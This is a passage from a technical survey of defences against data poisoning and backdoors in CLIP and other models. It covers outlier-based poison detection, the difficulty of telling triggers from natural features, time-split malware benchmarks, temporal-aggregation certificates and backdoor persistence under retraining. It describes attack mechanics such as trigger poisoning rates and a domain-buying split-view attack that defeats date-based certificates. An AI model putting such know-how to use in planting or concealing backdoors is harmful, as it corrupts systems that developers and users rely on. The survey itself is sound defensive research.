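Hashes and delays limit what an attacker can insert, but a developer who already has the data needs a way to search it for backdoor samples. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) developed a method for searching CLIP training data in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. A CLIP model converts images and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and training brings the embeddings of matching images and captions closer together. To classify a photograph, the model compares it with captions such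 as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest.

Huang and colleagues could obtain only 2.3 million of CC3M's 3.3 million images because some links had expired. They put a small black-and-white patch on 0.01% of these, about 230 images, and gave them captions about bananas. The resulting model classified every test image with the patch as a banana, an ASR of 100%. Less conspicuous triggers needed poisoning rates of up to 0.1% and had ASRs between 67% and 98%.

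The poisoned images form a tight group in the model's embeddings, far from everything else. To find them, the detector compares each image with a random batch of 2,048. One version uses a score called the simplified local outlier factor:

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in NN_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $q$ is the image under test, $NN_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours, and $d_k$ is the distance from a point to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. Huang and colleagues set $k$ to 16. If an image is 0.8 away from its 16th neighbour, and each of its neighbours is 0.4 away from its own 16th neighbour, the score is 2. An image in a region of even density scores about 1. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch contains only 0.2 poisoned images on average, so a poisoned image's neighbours are nearly all clean and far away.

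They report results mainly as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. They also report the share of clean images flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the poisoned ones. The last column of the table converts this share into an approximate number of images, out of the 2.3 million in their copy of CC3M.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | ASR | AUC | Clean images flagged (share) | Clean images flagged (number) |
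|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | 100.0% | 99.86% | 0.25% | 5,750 |
| Patch, clean-label | 0.07% | 95.0% | 97.10% | 11.23% | 258,000 |
| Blended image | 0.1% | 75.9% | 99.88% | 0.03% | 690 |
| WaNet | 0.1% | 83.8% | 99.85% | 0.30% | 6,900 |

The detector has an AUC of 99.86%, but it flags about 26 clean images for every poisoned one it catches. Because poisoned images are so rare in web data, an evaluation should report the number of false alarms as well as the AUC.

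The detector processed CC3M in about 15 minutes on four high-end graphics processors, compared with 4.1 hours for Anti-Backdoor Learning. The 15 minutes exclude training the CLIP model that supplies the embeddings, which took about 100 processor-hours, or roughly a day on the same four processors. Anti-Backdoor Learning had an AUC of only 28% for the patch, which is worse than guessing. It relies on low loss to identify poisoned examples, and this signal is noisier in CLIP training because an example's loss also depends on the other examples in its batch.

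False alarms matter less if a developer has enough data to discard some. Huang and colleagues scored images with a refinement of the same method, removed the 10% with the highest scores, and trained a new model on the rest. For the patch, ASR fell from 100% to 0%, while clean accuracy fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%. The low accuracy is normal for a CLIP model trained on so little data. The remaining ASR was higher for an image-filter trigger (9.6%) and for a mixture of three triggers with different targets (15%).

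The results depend on the dataset and the model. The AUC for the patch was 99.50% on CC12M, a larger set of captioned images, but 93.74% on RedCaps, which comes from Reddit. When a vision transformer replaced the original image model, the AUC for the clean-label attack fell to 71%. Huang and colleagues suggest using the original type of model for detection, whatever model the developer trains afterwards. They also tested an adaptive attacker who tried to lower the scores of poisoned images during training. The attack failed, but they tested it only with the patch, so it is unclear whether a trigger designed to spread the images out would work better. All of these tests used a single copy of each dataset and did not separate the data by date.

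### An accidental backdoor in CC3M

Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on CC3M without adding any poison and inspected the images with the highest scores. Many were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", which websites had returned in place of missing pictures. The placeholders were still paired with the original captions, which didn't match them. Link decay had therefore produced the kind of outliers the detector is designed to find.

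They also found 798 similar pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". The pictures made up about 0.03% of the dataset, a higher rate than the patch had needed. The researchers suspected that they acted as a backdoor trigger even though nobody had planted them. Such a pattern is sometimes called a natural trojan.

To test this, they searched for an image pattern that would make the model choose the birthday-cake caption. The pattern they found worked 92.38% of the time when pasted onto test photographs and tried on their own CC3M model. A similar search on a public model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, produced a pattern that worked 98.92% of the time.

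A search like this can find a pattern that fools a model with no backdoor, so they repeated it with a caption about great white sharks. The two resulting patterns worked 45.37% and 13.09% of the time. The difference supports their explanation, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The birthday-cake search started from one of the cake pictures, while the shark searches started from random noise. Also, the OpenCLIP model was trained on CC12M, whereas the count of 798 comes from CC3M. A stronger test would be to remove the cake pictures, retrain the model and repeat the search from the same starting picture. If the resulting pattern still worked, the cake pictures would not be the cause.

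The discovery creates a problem for anyone who evaluates a detector on web data. Evaluators usually label the images they poisoned as "poisoned" and everything else as "clean". Suppose a detector flags only the 230 images with the patch and the 798 cake pictures. By the usual labels, 78% of its alarms are false, but none are if the evaluator counts the cake pictures as a backdoor. The AUC would barely change, because 798 images are a tiny part of 2.3 million.

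Because of the placeholders, the count also depends on the download date. As more links die, some websites will return more placeholders, and a detector that flags them will appear to get worse even if neither the detector nor the attack has changed. An evaluator who compares detectors across years should therefore inspect a sample of the flagged images and count planted images, accidental backdoors and broken downloads separately.

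Never-poisoned twin models have the same weakness. A twin trained on CC3M without the planted images would still learn from the birthday cake images. We can measure the planted poison's effect by comparing against it, but we can't use it as an example of a model without backdoors.

### Telling a trigger from a natural feature

It may be impossible to label the cake pictures from the data alone. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a backdoor trigger is another feature of the data, and that nobody can separate triggers from natural features without assumptions about the data or the attack.

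They support this with two examples from ImageNet. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these pictures was more likely to classify other things as cats when they had a hat on. The poisoned pictures are plausible, since a cat can wear a hat, and every label is correct. In the other, they left the training data unchanged and found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph was enough to make an ordinary model classify it as "tennis ball". The models respond to the hat and the ball in the same way, although only the hat is an attack.

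Every defence must assume something that distinguishes poisoned examples from clean ones, and an attacker can try to violate that assumption. Many defences assume that poisoned examples stand apart in the model's internal representations, as Huang and colleagues' detector does. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean data. Clean-label attacks can violate the latter assumption. Some defences with mathematical guarantees assume that a model can do well using only features that appear in many examples. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because models also need rare features.

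They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average score for the label given in the dataset, on examples with feature $\phi$, when exactly $k$ training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

If a model's average score for the attacker's label rises from −5 with no poisoned examples to +5 with 100, the trigger's average strength is 0.1 per example. A successful backdoor must produce a rise like this, because the trigger should have no effect before poisoning and should produce the attacker's label afterwards. If a natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason why a defence should flag the planted one first.

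They tested the idea on CIFAR-10. For each attack, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data to estimate how every example affects the others. They then removed the most suspicious 10% of examples and trained a new model. In one test with 1.5% of the images poisoned, accuracy on triggered images rose from 19.9% to 85.1%, almost the same as on clean images.

The assumption failed in one of the eight settings, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Even half of the data contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, so the strength of the trigger was close to zero. Training each model on 30% of the data instead made the method work. But the researchers could see the failure because they knew which images were poisoned, and a real defender would not know this. Training 100,000 models would also be impossible at web scale, so the experiment supports the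 argument more than it offers a practical defence.

### What happens when new features appear

The argument of Khaddaj and colleagues has implications for data that change over time, although they did not study such data. Suppose a company launches a drink in an unusual can, and 300 pictures of it appear in the next crawl, with captions that name the drink. A model trained on the crawl learns to connect the can with the name. If someone then pastes the can onto another photograph, the model may name the drink, an effect like that of the tennis ball in ImageNet. A test of ASR would give the same result as for a backdoor, even though there was no attack.

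The can could set off each type of defence for a different reason:

| What the defence assumes about poison | Why the can might set it off |
|---|---|
| It stands apart in the model's representations | Few older images look like the can |
| The trigger is small | The can fills only a small part of each picture |
| It doesn't improve accuracy on clean data | Clean data from before the launch contain no cans |
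| The trigger is the strongest feature | The model knows nothing about the can at first, so each picture has a large effect |

The third row shows why the date of the reference data matters. If the defender's clean images predate the launch, pictures of the can will appear useless and the defence may discard them. The model would then fail to recognise the drink, but clean accuracy on the usual, older test set would stay the same because that set contains no cans either. Only test images from after the launch would reveal the loss.

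The false alarms might stop once the can became common enough for its pictures to have one another as neighbours, but Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this could take a long time. When they raised the poisoning rate for the patch, the AUC was still 99.87% at 5%, a share of web images that few new products will ever reach, and fell to 63% at 10%.

However, most new features are more varied than a patch. People photograph a can from different angles and describe it in their own words. The detector did worse on the clean-label attack, where the captions also varied, so it may raise fewer false alarms for ordinary photographs of a new product. Repetitive material probably poses the greatest risk of false alarms, such as an advertising campaign that uses one picture and one caption on hundreds of pages. The birthday cakes are an example. Testing this prediction would require a dataset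 in which someone had labelled the genuine new features by date, along with the planted triggers.

A defender can also use information from outside the images. A hash check shows whether a file has changed, so it doesn't have to distinguish a trigger from a feature. But it can't show whether a picture that is new to the index is trustworthy. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image and caption only if they appear together on many different websites, which would force an attacker to control many sites. A real product would eventually pass this test, but it might appear on only a few websites in the first weeks after its launch, so a model trained on data filtered this way would learn about it late.

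## Benchmarks that split data by date

A time-based split, unlike a random one, can show how a defence would treat a product that appears after the defence is finished, because all the test data are newer than the data used to build the model or defence. Malware researchers have used time-based splits for years and have measured how much random splits exaggerate a classifier's performance. One benchmark made from news headlines combines a time-based split with data poisoning but leaves out the usual detection and purification methods.

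### Testing malware classifiers in date order

A malware classifier looks at features of an app, such as the permissions it requests, and decides whether the app is malicious. Researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged apps that are malware) with recall $R$ (the share of malware that the classifier flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Published F1 scores for Android malware classifiers have reached 0.99, where 1 is perfect. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that many of these scores were too high because the classifiers had trained on data newer than some of the data used to test them.

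The usual test was ten-fold cross-validation. The researcher divides the apps at random into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, repeating this until each part has been the test set. But malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random division puts members of nearly every family in the training data. The classifier then mostly has to recognise relatives of malware it was trained on, whereas in real use it would also face families that appeared after its training.

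The extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), sets out three constraints for a realistic test. The first is that every training example must be older than every test example:

$$\text{time}(s_i) < \text{time}(s_j) \quad \text{for all } s_i \in Tr,\; s_j \in Ts$$

where $Tr$ is the training set and $Ts$ the test set. The second is that malware and harmless apps must come from the same period. This applies within each slot of the test, such as a month, and should also hold for the training data. The third is that the share of malware in the test must be close to its share in the real world, which Kan and colleagues put at about 10% for Android.

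Breaking the third constraint can hide the effects of time, even though the constraint doesn't involve dates. Suppose a classifier catches 60% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. In a test of 1,000 apps with 10% malware, it flags 60 malicious apps and 45 harmless ones, so its precision is 57% and its F1 score is 0.59. With 90% malware, the same classifier flags 540 malicious apps and 5 harmless ones, which raises its precision to 99% and its F1 score to 0.75. Pendlebury and colleagues measured a larger effect when they changed the training data as well. Drebin, a widely used classifier, had an F1 score of 0.58 on later apps when malware made up 10% of both the training and test sets, and 0.94 when it made up 90% of both.

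Tests of poison detectors can be misleading in the same way. A detector's precision at BackdoorBench's highest poisoning rate, 10%, is a poor predictor of its precision on web data, where poison may be thousands of times rarer.

### Area under time

To compare classifiers whose performance changes from month to month, the TESSERACT researchers introduced a measure called area under time, or AUT. If $\mathbb{P}(X_k)$ is the value of some performance metric in test slot $k$, and there are $N$ slots, then

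$$\text{AUT}(\mathbb{P}, N) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{\mathbb{P}(X_{k+1}) + \mathbb{P}(X_k)}{2}$$

For a classifier with F1 scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 in three successive months, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.65 and 0.45, so the AUT is 0.55. AUT is therefore a weighted average in which the first and last months count half as much as the others.

Kan and colleagues used 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a scanning service, flagged it, and as harmless if none did. They left out apps flagged by one to three engines. They trained Drebin and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from each of the following 48 months.

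| Test | Measure | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | F1 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2018 | AUT of F1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| The same, with monthly retraining on all new apps | AUT of F1 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The random split therefore exaggerated performance by about 0.35. Monthly retraining recovered most of the loss, which suggests that old training data caused much of it. But retraining required labels for 201,490 new apps. When Kan and colleagues labelled only the 1% of each month's apps with the least certain predictions (1,993 in total), AUT was 0.63 for Drebin and 0.65 for DeepDrebin. A developer who wanted to update a poison detector this way would need labelled examples of recent poison, which attackers don't disclose.

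A single AUT value does not show when performance declines. Drebin's AUT was 0.72 in the first test year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two. The length of the test can also change which method looks best. In the 2018 paper, which had two years of test data, the neural network seemed to withstand change better than the older methods, but this advantage disappeared over four years.

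AUT works with any metric, so a tester could apply it to a backdoor's attack success rate (ASR), where lower is better. But averaging could hide dangerous months. If a backdoor works every time in two consecutive months in the middle of a 24-month test and never in the others, the AUT of ASR is only 0.09. The highest monthly ASR would be more informative for a developer who has to release a model every month.

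The effect of a time-based split also depends on the data. For Windows programs, Kan and colleagues found an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months. For PDF files it was 0.97, though that test covered only ten weeks. They suggest that Android malware changes faster because the Android platform changes faster. We therefore can't use a large drop for Android apps to predict the size of the drop for web text or images.

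### Year-based splits in AndroTruth

*AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger drop on a different task. Its dataset has 8,172 Android malware samples from 187 families, dating from 2016 to 2025, and the classifier has to name the family. The family labels come from security experts' published reports. Antivirus labels are less stable. When other researchers rescanned an older dataset, about 19% of its family labels had changed.

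The classifiers AndMFC and Meta-MAMC were each about 97% accurate in random five-fold tests. Bai and colleagues then trained both classifiers on samples from before a chosen year and tested them on later samples from the same families.

| Split year | Training samples | Test samples | AndMFC accuracy | Meta-MAMC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 565 | 791 | 11.5% | 3.2% |
| 2021 | 1,038 | 2,163 | 18.2% | 3.0% |
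| 2022 | 1,245 | 1,861 | 29.9% | 75.6% |

Time probably accounts for only part of this drop, because the time-based tests had fewer training samples (565 to 1,245, compared with more than 6,000 in the random tests). Bai and colleagues also trained on every sample from before the split year, which raised the number to between 4,451 and 5,728, but AndMFC's accuracy remained between 10% and 26%. The extra samples came mainly from families that were not in the test, so the classifiers still had few examples of the tested families. A random split with equally few examples per family would separate the effect of time from the effect of having less data.

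Meta-MAMC's jump to 75.6% is also misleading. Its macro-F1, which gives every family equal weight, was only 20% on the same split, so it must have done well on a few large families and badly on most of the others. Godfather, a banking-malware family, makes up 14% of the dataset and accounts for much of a 2023 surge in samples. A classifier that learned to recognise Godfather would become much more accurate on later samples even if it had improved at nothing else.

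### When a classifier learns the date

TESSERACT's second constraint guards against a mismatch in dates between malware and harmless apps. Researchers often get the two from different sources, which may cover different years. Android adds new programming functions over time, so if all the malware predates a certain function, a classifier can separate the two classes by checking for that function, without learning anything about malicious behaviour.

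Both versions of the study include a test in which the malware and the harmless apps come from periods that don't overlap. The table compares F1 scores on this test with those on the realistic test. MaMaDroid is a classifier that models the order in which an app calls Android functions.

| Dataset and classifier | Realistic test | Classes from different periods |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016, Drebin | 0.58 | 0.77 |
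| 2014–2016, MaMaDroid | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 2014–2018, Drebin | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 2014–2018, DeepDrebin | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The mismatch made both classifiers look much better in the earlier dataset, but in the larger one it made Drebin look worse and hardly affected DeepDrebin. A tester therefore can't correct for the mismatch by subtracting a fixed amount. Signs of age help a classifier only if they point to the same class in the test as in training, which may explain why the direction of the effect varies. The choice of years also differs between the two columns, so the differences between them don't measure the effect of the mismatch alone.

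The same error could affect a test of poison detection. Suppose a researcher adds 100 poisoned pages written in 2025 to 1,000 clean web pages from a 2015 crawl. A useless detector flags every page that mentions something invented after 2020, as 60% of pages from 2025 do. It flags 60 of the poisoned pages and no clean ones, so its precision is 100%. If the clean pages also come from 2025, it flags 600 of them as well, and its precision falls to 9%.

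Image benchmarks usually avoid this problem because the researcher makes poisoned examples by altering images from the dataset itself. It is more likely with web text, where an attacker would add new documents. A researcher can reduce the risk by basing each poisoned page on a clean page from the same month. As a further check, the researcher can add harmless pages made by the same process but without the trigger. If the detector flags these as often as the poisoned ones, it is responding to their age or to the way they were made.

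Dates can also be a legitimate clue. An attacker who is active for two months can add poison only during those two months, however many pages they write. Wang and Feizi based a model of data poisoning on this limit.

### Earliness and duration

Most research on poisoning limits the attacker to a certain number of poisoned examples. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, limit the attacker's time instead. They point out that a defender often has no basis for choosing the number of examples, because someone who can post one poisoned page can usually post many more.

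In their model, every training example has the form $(x, y, t)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the label and $t$ is the birth date, the time at which the example became available for collection. Time runs in whole steps, such as months. The attacker can insert any number of examples and remove any number of clean ones. If $D_{\text{clean}}$ is the dataset that the developer would have collected without an attack, the developer actually trains on

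$$D' = (D_{\text{clean}} \setminus D_{\text{remove}}) \cup D_{\text{insert}}$$

The attack succeeds on an input $x_0$ if the model trained on $D'$ gives it a label other than the true one, $y_0$.

Wang and Feizi describe an attack by two lengths of time. Let $D_{\text{poison}}$ contain all the examples that the attacker inserts or removes, and let $t_{\text{end}}$ be the time when data collection ends. Earliness measures how long before the end of collection the attack began:

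$$\tau_{\text{earliness}} = t_{\text{end}} - \min_{(x,y,t)\in D_{\text{poison}}} t + 1$$

Duration measures how long it lasted:

$$\tau_{\text{duration}} = \max_{(x,y,t)\in D_{\text{poison}}} t \;-\; \min_{(x,y,t)\in D_{\text{poison}}} t + 1$$

If collection ends in month 70 and the poisoned examples have birth dates from month 64 to month 66, earliness is 7 months and duration is 3. The two measures distinguish attacks that need different protection. Poison posted in a single month, 20 months ago, has a duration of 1 but a high earliness, while poison posted in each of the last five months has an earliness and a duration of 5.

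A model is robust on an input up to an earliness of $\tau$ if no attack with earliness $\tau$ or less can make it give the wrong label, however many examples the attacker changes. Wang and Feizi define robustness to duration in the same way.

The definitions assume that the attacker cannot set birth dates directly, so no poisoned example can have a date from before the attack started or after it ended. The threat model still allows the attacker to choose when to post. It also allows them to block a clean example from appearing and submit it themselves later, which gives it a later date.

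### The news-headline benchmark

Wang and Feizi measured this kind of robustness using headlines from the news site HuffPost, each with a publication date and one of 41 categories, such as politics or travel. The task is to predict each headline's category. They kept 191,939 headlines from February 2012 to December 2017, because HuffPost stopped maintaining a full archive in 2018.

The benchmark imitates a developer who collects data continuously and updates the model every month. Months are numbered from 0 to 70, and the model that classifies headlines from month $i$ may train only on months 0 to $i-1$. Testing starts at month 36 (February 2015) so that the first model can train on three years of data. This leaves 91,329 test headlines.

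The score is called the robust fraction. For a limit $\tau$ on earliness or duration, it is

$$\text{RF}(\tau) = \frac{1}{91{,}329}\sum_{i=36}^{70}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D_i} r_\tau(x,y)$$

where $D_i$ is the set of headlines from month $i$. The value of $r_\tau(x,y)$ is 1 if the model classifies the headline correctly and no attack within the limit could change that, and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0$ there is no attack, and the robust fraction is simply clean accuracy.

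Wang and Feizi first measured how accuracy depends on the age of the training data by training classifiers on either the latest month of data or a longer period.

| Category | Trained on latest month | Trained on latest 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| All headlines | 54.09% | 53.15% |
| World news | 59.00% | 25.56% |
| Politics | 62.13% | 53.96% |
| Travel | 52.30% | 62.26% |
| College | 42.30% | 57.28% |

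Training on twelve times as many months of data made the classifier slightly worse overall, but there were large changes in opposite directions across categories. The older headlines hurt performance on world news and improved it on travel and college. Some of this may reflect changes at HuffPost rather than in the news, because most categories were active in only some of the months.

The time-based split doesn't cover all the training data. The classifiers use RoBERTa, a language model that other researchers had already trained, to convert each headline into 768 numbers, and only a small final layer learns from HuffPost data. RoBERTa dates from 2019, after the last headline in the benchmark, so its training text may have included information about the events in the test headlines. This breaks TESSERACT's first constraint if we count RoBERTa as part of the model. The robustness results also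 assume that nobody poisoned RoBERTa.

### Temporal aggregation

Wang and Feizi propose a simple defence called temporal aggregation. Each month, the developer trains a new classifier on the latest $n$ months of data and keeps the earlier classifiers. The $k$ most recent classifiers vote on each headline, which gets the label with the most votes. Ties go to the label that comes first in a fixed order. Wang and Feizi call $n$ the base coverage and $k$ the aggregation size.

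The defence works because recent poison cannot affect older classifiers. If an attack began $\tau$ months before the end of collection, only the last $\tau$ classifiers can have trained on poisoned data. The others are the same as they would have been without the attack, provided that training is deterministic, which Wang and Feizi ensure by fixing the random seeds.

A defender can therefore check whether an attack could have changed the result of a particular vote. Let $i$ be the current month, $f_j$ the classifier from month $j$, and $y$ the winning label. The result is certified up to an earliness of $\tau$ if, for every other label $y'$,

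$$\sum_{j=i-k+1}^{i-\tau}\mathbb{1}[f_j(x)=y] \;\ge\; \sum_{j=i-k+1}^{i-\tau}\mathbb{1}[f_j(x)=y'] + \min(\tau,k) + \mathbb{1}[y>y']$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The two sums count the votes of the classifiers that the attack can't have reached. The term $\min(\tau,k)$ gives all the remaining votes to the rival label, which is the worst case. The final term covers ties.

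Suppose seven monthly classifiers vote on a headline, and "politics" wins. If the poison is confined to the last two months, the other five classifiers are unaffected. Four of them vote for politics and one for travel. In the worst case, the attack makes the two newest classifiers vote for travel. Politics still wins by four to three, so the result is certified.

Now suppose the poison may go back three months. Only four classifiers are certainly unaffected, and they vote three to one for politics. If the other three all vote for travel, travel wins four to three, so the result is not certified at three months. This means only that the votes are not enough to rule out a successful attack, not that an attack has happened or would succeed.

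| Months that may contain poison | Unaffected votes for politics | Unaffected votes for travel | Worst-case total for travel | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | No |

The certificate for duration is similar, but the defender must consider every period in which the attack could have taken place, including periods that ended long ago. A two-month attack can affect two neighbouring classifiers if each trains on one month of data, and three if each trains on two months, because each poisoned month then enters two training sets. In general, if each classifier trains on $n$ months of data, an attack that lasts $\tau$ months can affect at most $\tau + n - 1$ classifiers. In the example with seven votes, suppose that both of the newest classifiers also voted for politics, making the total six to one. The result is then certified against any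 two-month attack if $n=1$, but not if $n=2$.

### How much robustness the defence provides

Wang and Feizi tested 20 combinations, with $n$ from 1 to 12 months and $k$ from 6 to 24 classifiers. They summarise the results in words for only one combination, $n=1$ and $k=24$. With these settings, the defence was provably robust for a sizeable share of the test headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months before the end of collection, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Clean accuracy fell only slightly.

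These results are close to the limit of what voting can achieve. Even if all 24 classifiers agree, the certificate fails once the attacker may control more than half of them, so no headline can be certified against an attack lasting more than 12 months. This limit is lower when each classifier trains on a longer period. With $n=12$ and $k=24$, a unanimous vote can be certified against an attack of one month at most.

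The robust fraction is also limited by clean accuracy, since a headline counts only if the model classifies it correctly. The baseline accuracy is 54.09%, so nearly half of the headlines fail this condition even without an attack. This makes 54%, which Wang and Feizi use, a better point of comparison for the robust fractions than 100%.

The benchmark computes certificates for ordinary headlines. These certificates don't show what happens when an attacker adds a backdoor trigger to a headline, because the trigger makes it a different input and the classifiers may vote differently. The theorem holds for any input, so a defender could compute a new certificate for the triggered headline when it arrives. This would show whether poison from the last few months could have decided the vote, but not whether the label is correct, because the trigger words could confuse even a clean classifier. The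 published robust fractions don't measure how often triggered headlines would receive a certificate.

It is also unclear how to use this defence for a large generative model. Keeping 24 small classifiers takes little compute when they share RoBERTa, but training a separate large model on each month of web data would take a lot. Language models also produce free text, and two models rarely give identical answers, so a developer would need another way to count votes.

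### Can attackers control the dates?

The assumption about birth dates is reasonable for HuffPost headlines and Wikipedia edits. Someone might get poisoned text published on either site, but the site records when it appeared. A person who runs their own website, however, can put any publication date they like on a page.

Split-view poisoning, which changes the content at an old address, can make poisoned content appear older than it is, even when the page carries no false date. Suppose an index lists an image in month 10, an attacker replaces it in month 68, and collection ends in month 70. If the developer uses the date in the index, the poisoned image has a birth date of month 10 and an earliness of 61 months, although the attacker has been active for only three.

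An attacker could severely undermine temporal aggregation by buying domains whose images entered the index in each of the last 24 months and replacing all the images on one day. A developer who then downloaded the images and sorted them by index date would put poison in the training data of all 24 classifiers. Any certificate against two-month attacks would be wrong, because it assumes that such an attack can reach only two classifiers.

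Wang and Feizi allow a different definition that avoids this problem. A developer who collects data continuously can set an example's birth date to when they first saw it. The replacement image then gets a date of month 68 or later. This works only if the date is attached to the content rather than the address, so the developer has to detect when the file at an old address changes, for example by comparing hashes. This doesn't help someone who downloads a whole index at once, because every example then has the same birth date and the data can't be split by month.

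Dating examples by first download also creates a problem for testing, because harmless changes produce new files too. If each changed file received a new date, 62% of the surviving images in Carlini and colleagues' 2023 copy of CC3M would appear to be new, even though many may still show the same picture. A time-based split would then put old pictures in the test set and make the test too easy. An evaluation on web data should therefore record both the date when an example could first have entered the training data, for the certificate, and the date when its content first existed, for the split.

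Malware researchers can partly check the dates in their datasets. Kan and colleagues compared the dates of 25,000 apps in their dataset with the dates when VirusTotal first received them, and the two always matched within the period they studied. They also recommend discarding impossible dates and looking for apps that use functions introduced after their supposed release. Researchers could similarly check web text for pages that mention events that happened after their stated date, though a careful attacker could leave such references out.

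First-seen dates can also be late. In AndroTruth, about 6% of the samples appeared in an expert's report before anyone submitted them to VirusTotal. Bai and colleagues date samples by when they were submitted, so the dates for these samples must be later than the true ones. A late date can put malware that experts already knew about into a test of future malware, but it does not invalidate a certificate if the developer actually collected the example on that date.

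### What the headline benchmark does not test

Wang and Feizi treated the headlines as clean and, without carrying out any attacks, used the votes to calculate which attacks could not change each result. This gives a guarantee that testing a finite set of attacks could not, but the benchmark therefore has no triggers, victim models or measurements of ASR. Many results without a certificate might survive a real attack, since few attackers could control every vote of every classifier they reached.

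They also didn't test detection or purification methods. They suggest that detectors might benefit from a limit on the attacker's time, because a slower attack would give the detector more data to examine, but leave this for future work. A defence such as fine-tuning can't simply be added to the benchmark, because the robust fraction counts a headline only if no attack within the time limit could succeed, and fine-tuning comes with no proof of that. A tester could run several attacks and count the headlines that survive all of them, but this would give only an upper limit on the robust fraction, because an untried attack might succeed where those failed.

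The malware benchmarks test classifiers on data from later periods, but they don't include tampering with the training data. Kan and colleagues describe attacks on machine learning as a deliberately created worst case of changing data, and argue that researchers need to remove the errors in ordinary tests before they can realistically evaluate defences against such attacks.

The headline data are also far smaller than a web crawl, and each classifier trains on only a few months of them. With $n=1$, poison from one month affects one classifier, which drops out of the vote 24 months later. Developers of large models more often keep training a single model on new data, so a backdoor may persist long after the attacker stops posting. Measuring this persistence requires testing ASR after each update, which the headline benchmark does not do.

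## Experiments on models that are repeatedly retrained

Developers often keep a model up to date by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on newer data. If an attacker poisons one round of data and then stops, every later update uses only clean examples. Ordinary backdoors usually fade during these updates, but backdoors designed to last can survive every update that researchers have tried.

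### Survivability

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, introduced a measure of how long a backdoor lasts. Its survivability is the number of model updates after poisoning stops during which the attack success rate (ASR) stays above a chosen threshold. If $\text{ASR}_j$ is the ASR after the $j$-th clean update and $\gamma$ is the threshold, then

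$$S_\gamma = \max\{\,m : \text{ASR}_j > \gamma \text{ for every } j \le m\,\}$$

If the ASR after each of five clean updates is 96%, 81%, 62%, 48% and 55%, survivability is 3 with a threshold of 50% and 1 with a threshold of 90%. The recovery to 55% doesn't count because the ASR had already fallen below 50%. Survivability measures how long the effect lasted, unlike earliness and duration, which describe when the attacker was active.

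Two survivability figures are comparable only if the thresholds and the updates are similar. Li and colleagues used a threshold of 50%, and each of their updates was five passes through tens of thousands of images. Another developer's updates might be much smaller. They followed each backdoor for up to 14 clean updates, so a score of 14 means "at least 14", and any average that includes such scores may be too low.

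### Updating a model as its images drift

Li and colleagues split the training images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 in half. They trained an initial model on the first half and used the second half for 15 updates, changing the images a little more each time. They rotated the MNIST digits by a further 4 degrees per update, reaching 60 degrees at the last, and shifted the colours of the CIFAR-10 images. They changed the test images to match. Over the 15 rounds, the accuracy of a model that received no updates fell from 99% to 46% on MNIST and from 92% to 74% on CIFAR-10.

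The experiments used three attacks, BadNets, Blend and WaNet, and normally poisoned 10% of either the initial training data or the data for the first update. With all three, the attack success rate (ASR) declined over the clean updates that followed, while clean accuracy stayed about the same. Larger changes in the data between updates made ASR fall faster, probably because a model makes more errors on less familiar images, so training changes it more.

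Backdoors usually lasted longer when the poison was in the initial training data than when it was in the first update. Li and colleagues suggest that full training embeds the backdoor more broadly in the model. But the initial CIFAR-10 training made 80 passes over the poisoned images, compared with five when the poison was in an update, so the experiment doesn't show whether timing or repetition mattered more.

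As the poisoning rate increased, backdoor survivability first rose, then fell and eventually reached zero for every attack on both datasets. Li and colleagues do not explain this pattern. The cause may be the one Wu and colleagues proposed for a similar pattern in BackdoorBench, where fine-tuning changed the more heavily poisoned model more. A benchmark that uses only a high poisoning rate could underestimate how persistent backdoors are.

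More visible triggers also lasted longer. Survivability rose when the researchers enlarged the BadNets patch, made the Blend image stronger or increased the distortion in WaNet. An attacker who makes a trigger harder to notice may therefore have less time to use it.

All of these changes are forms of covariate shift, because a tilted 7 is still a 7. They don't introduce new objects or meanings, as several years of web data would. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated changes don't capture real ones, so we can't use their results to estimate how many months a backdoor would last in a model trained on successive web crawls.

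### A learning rate that removes backdoors

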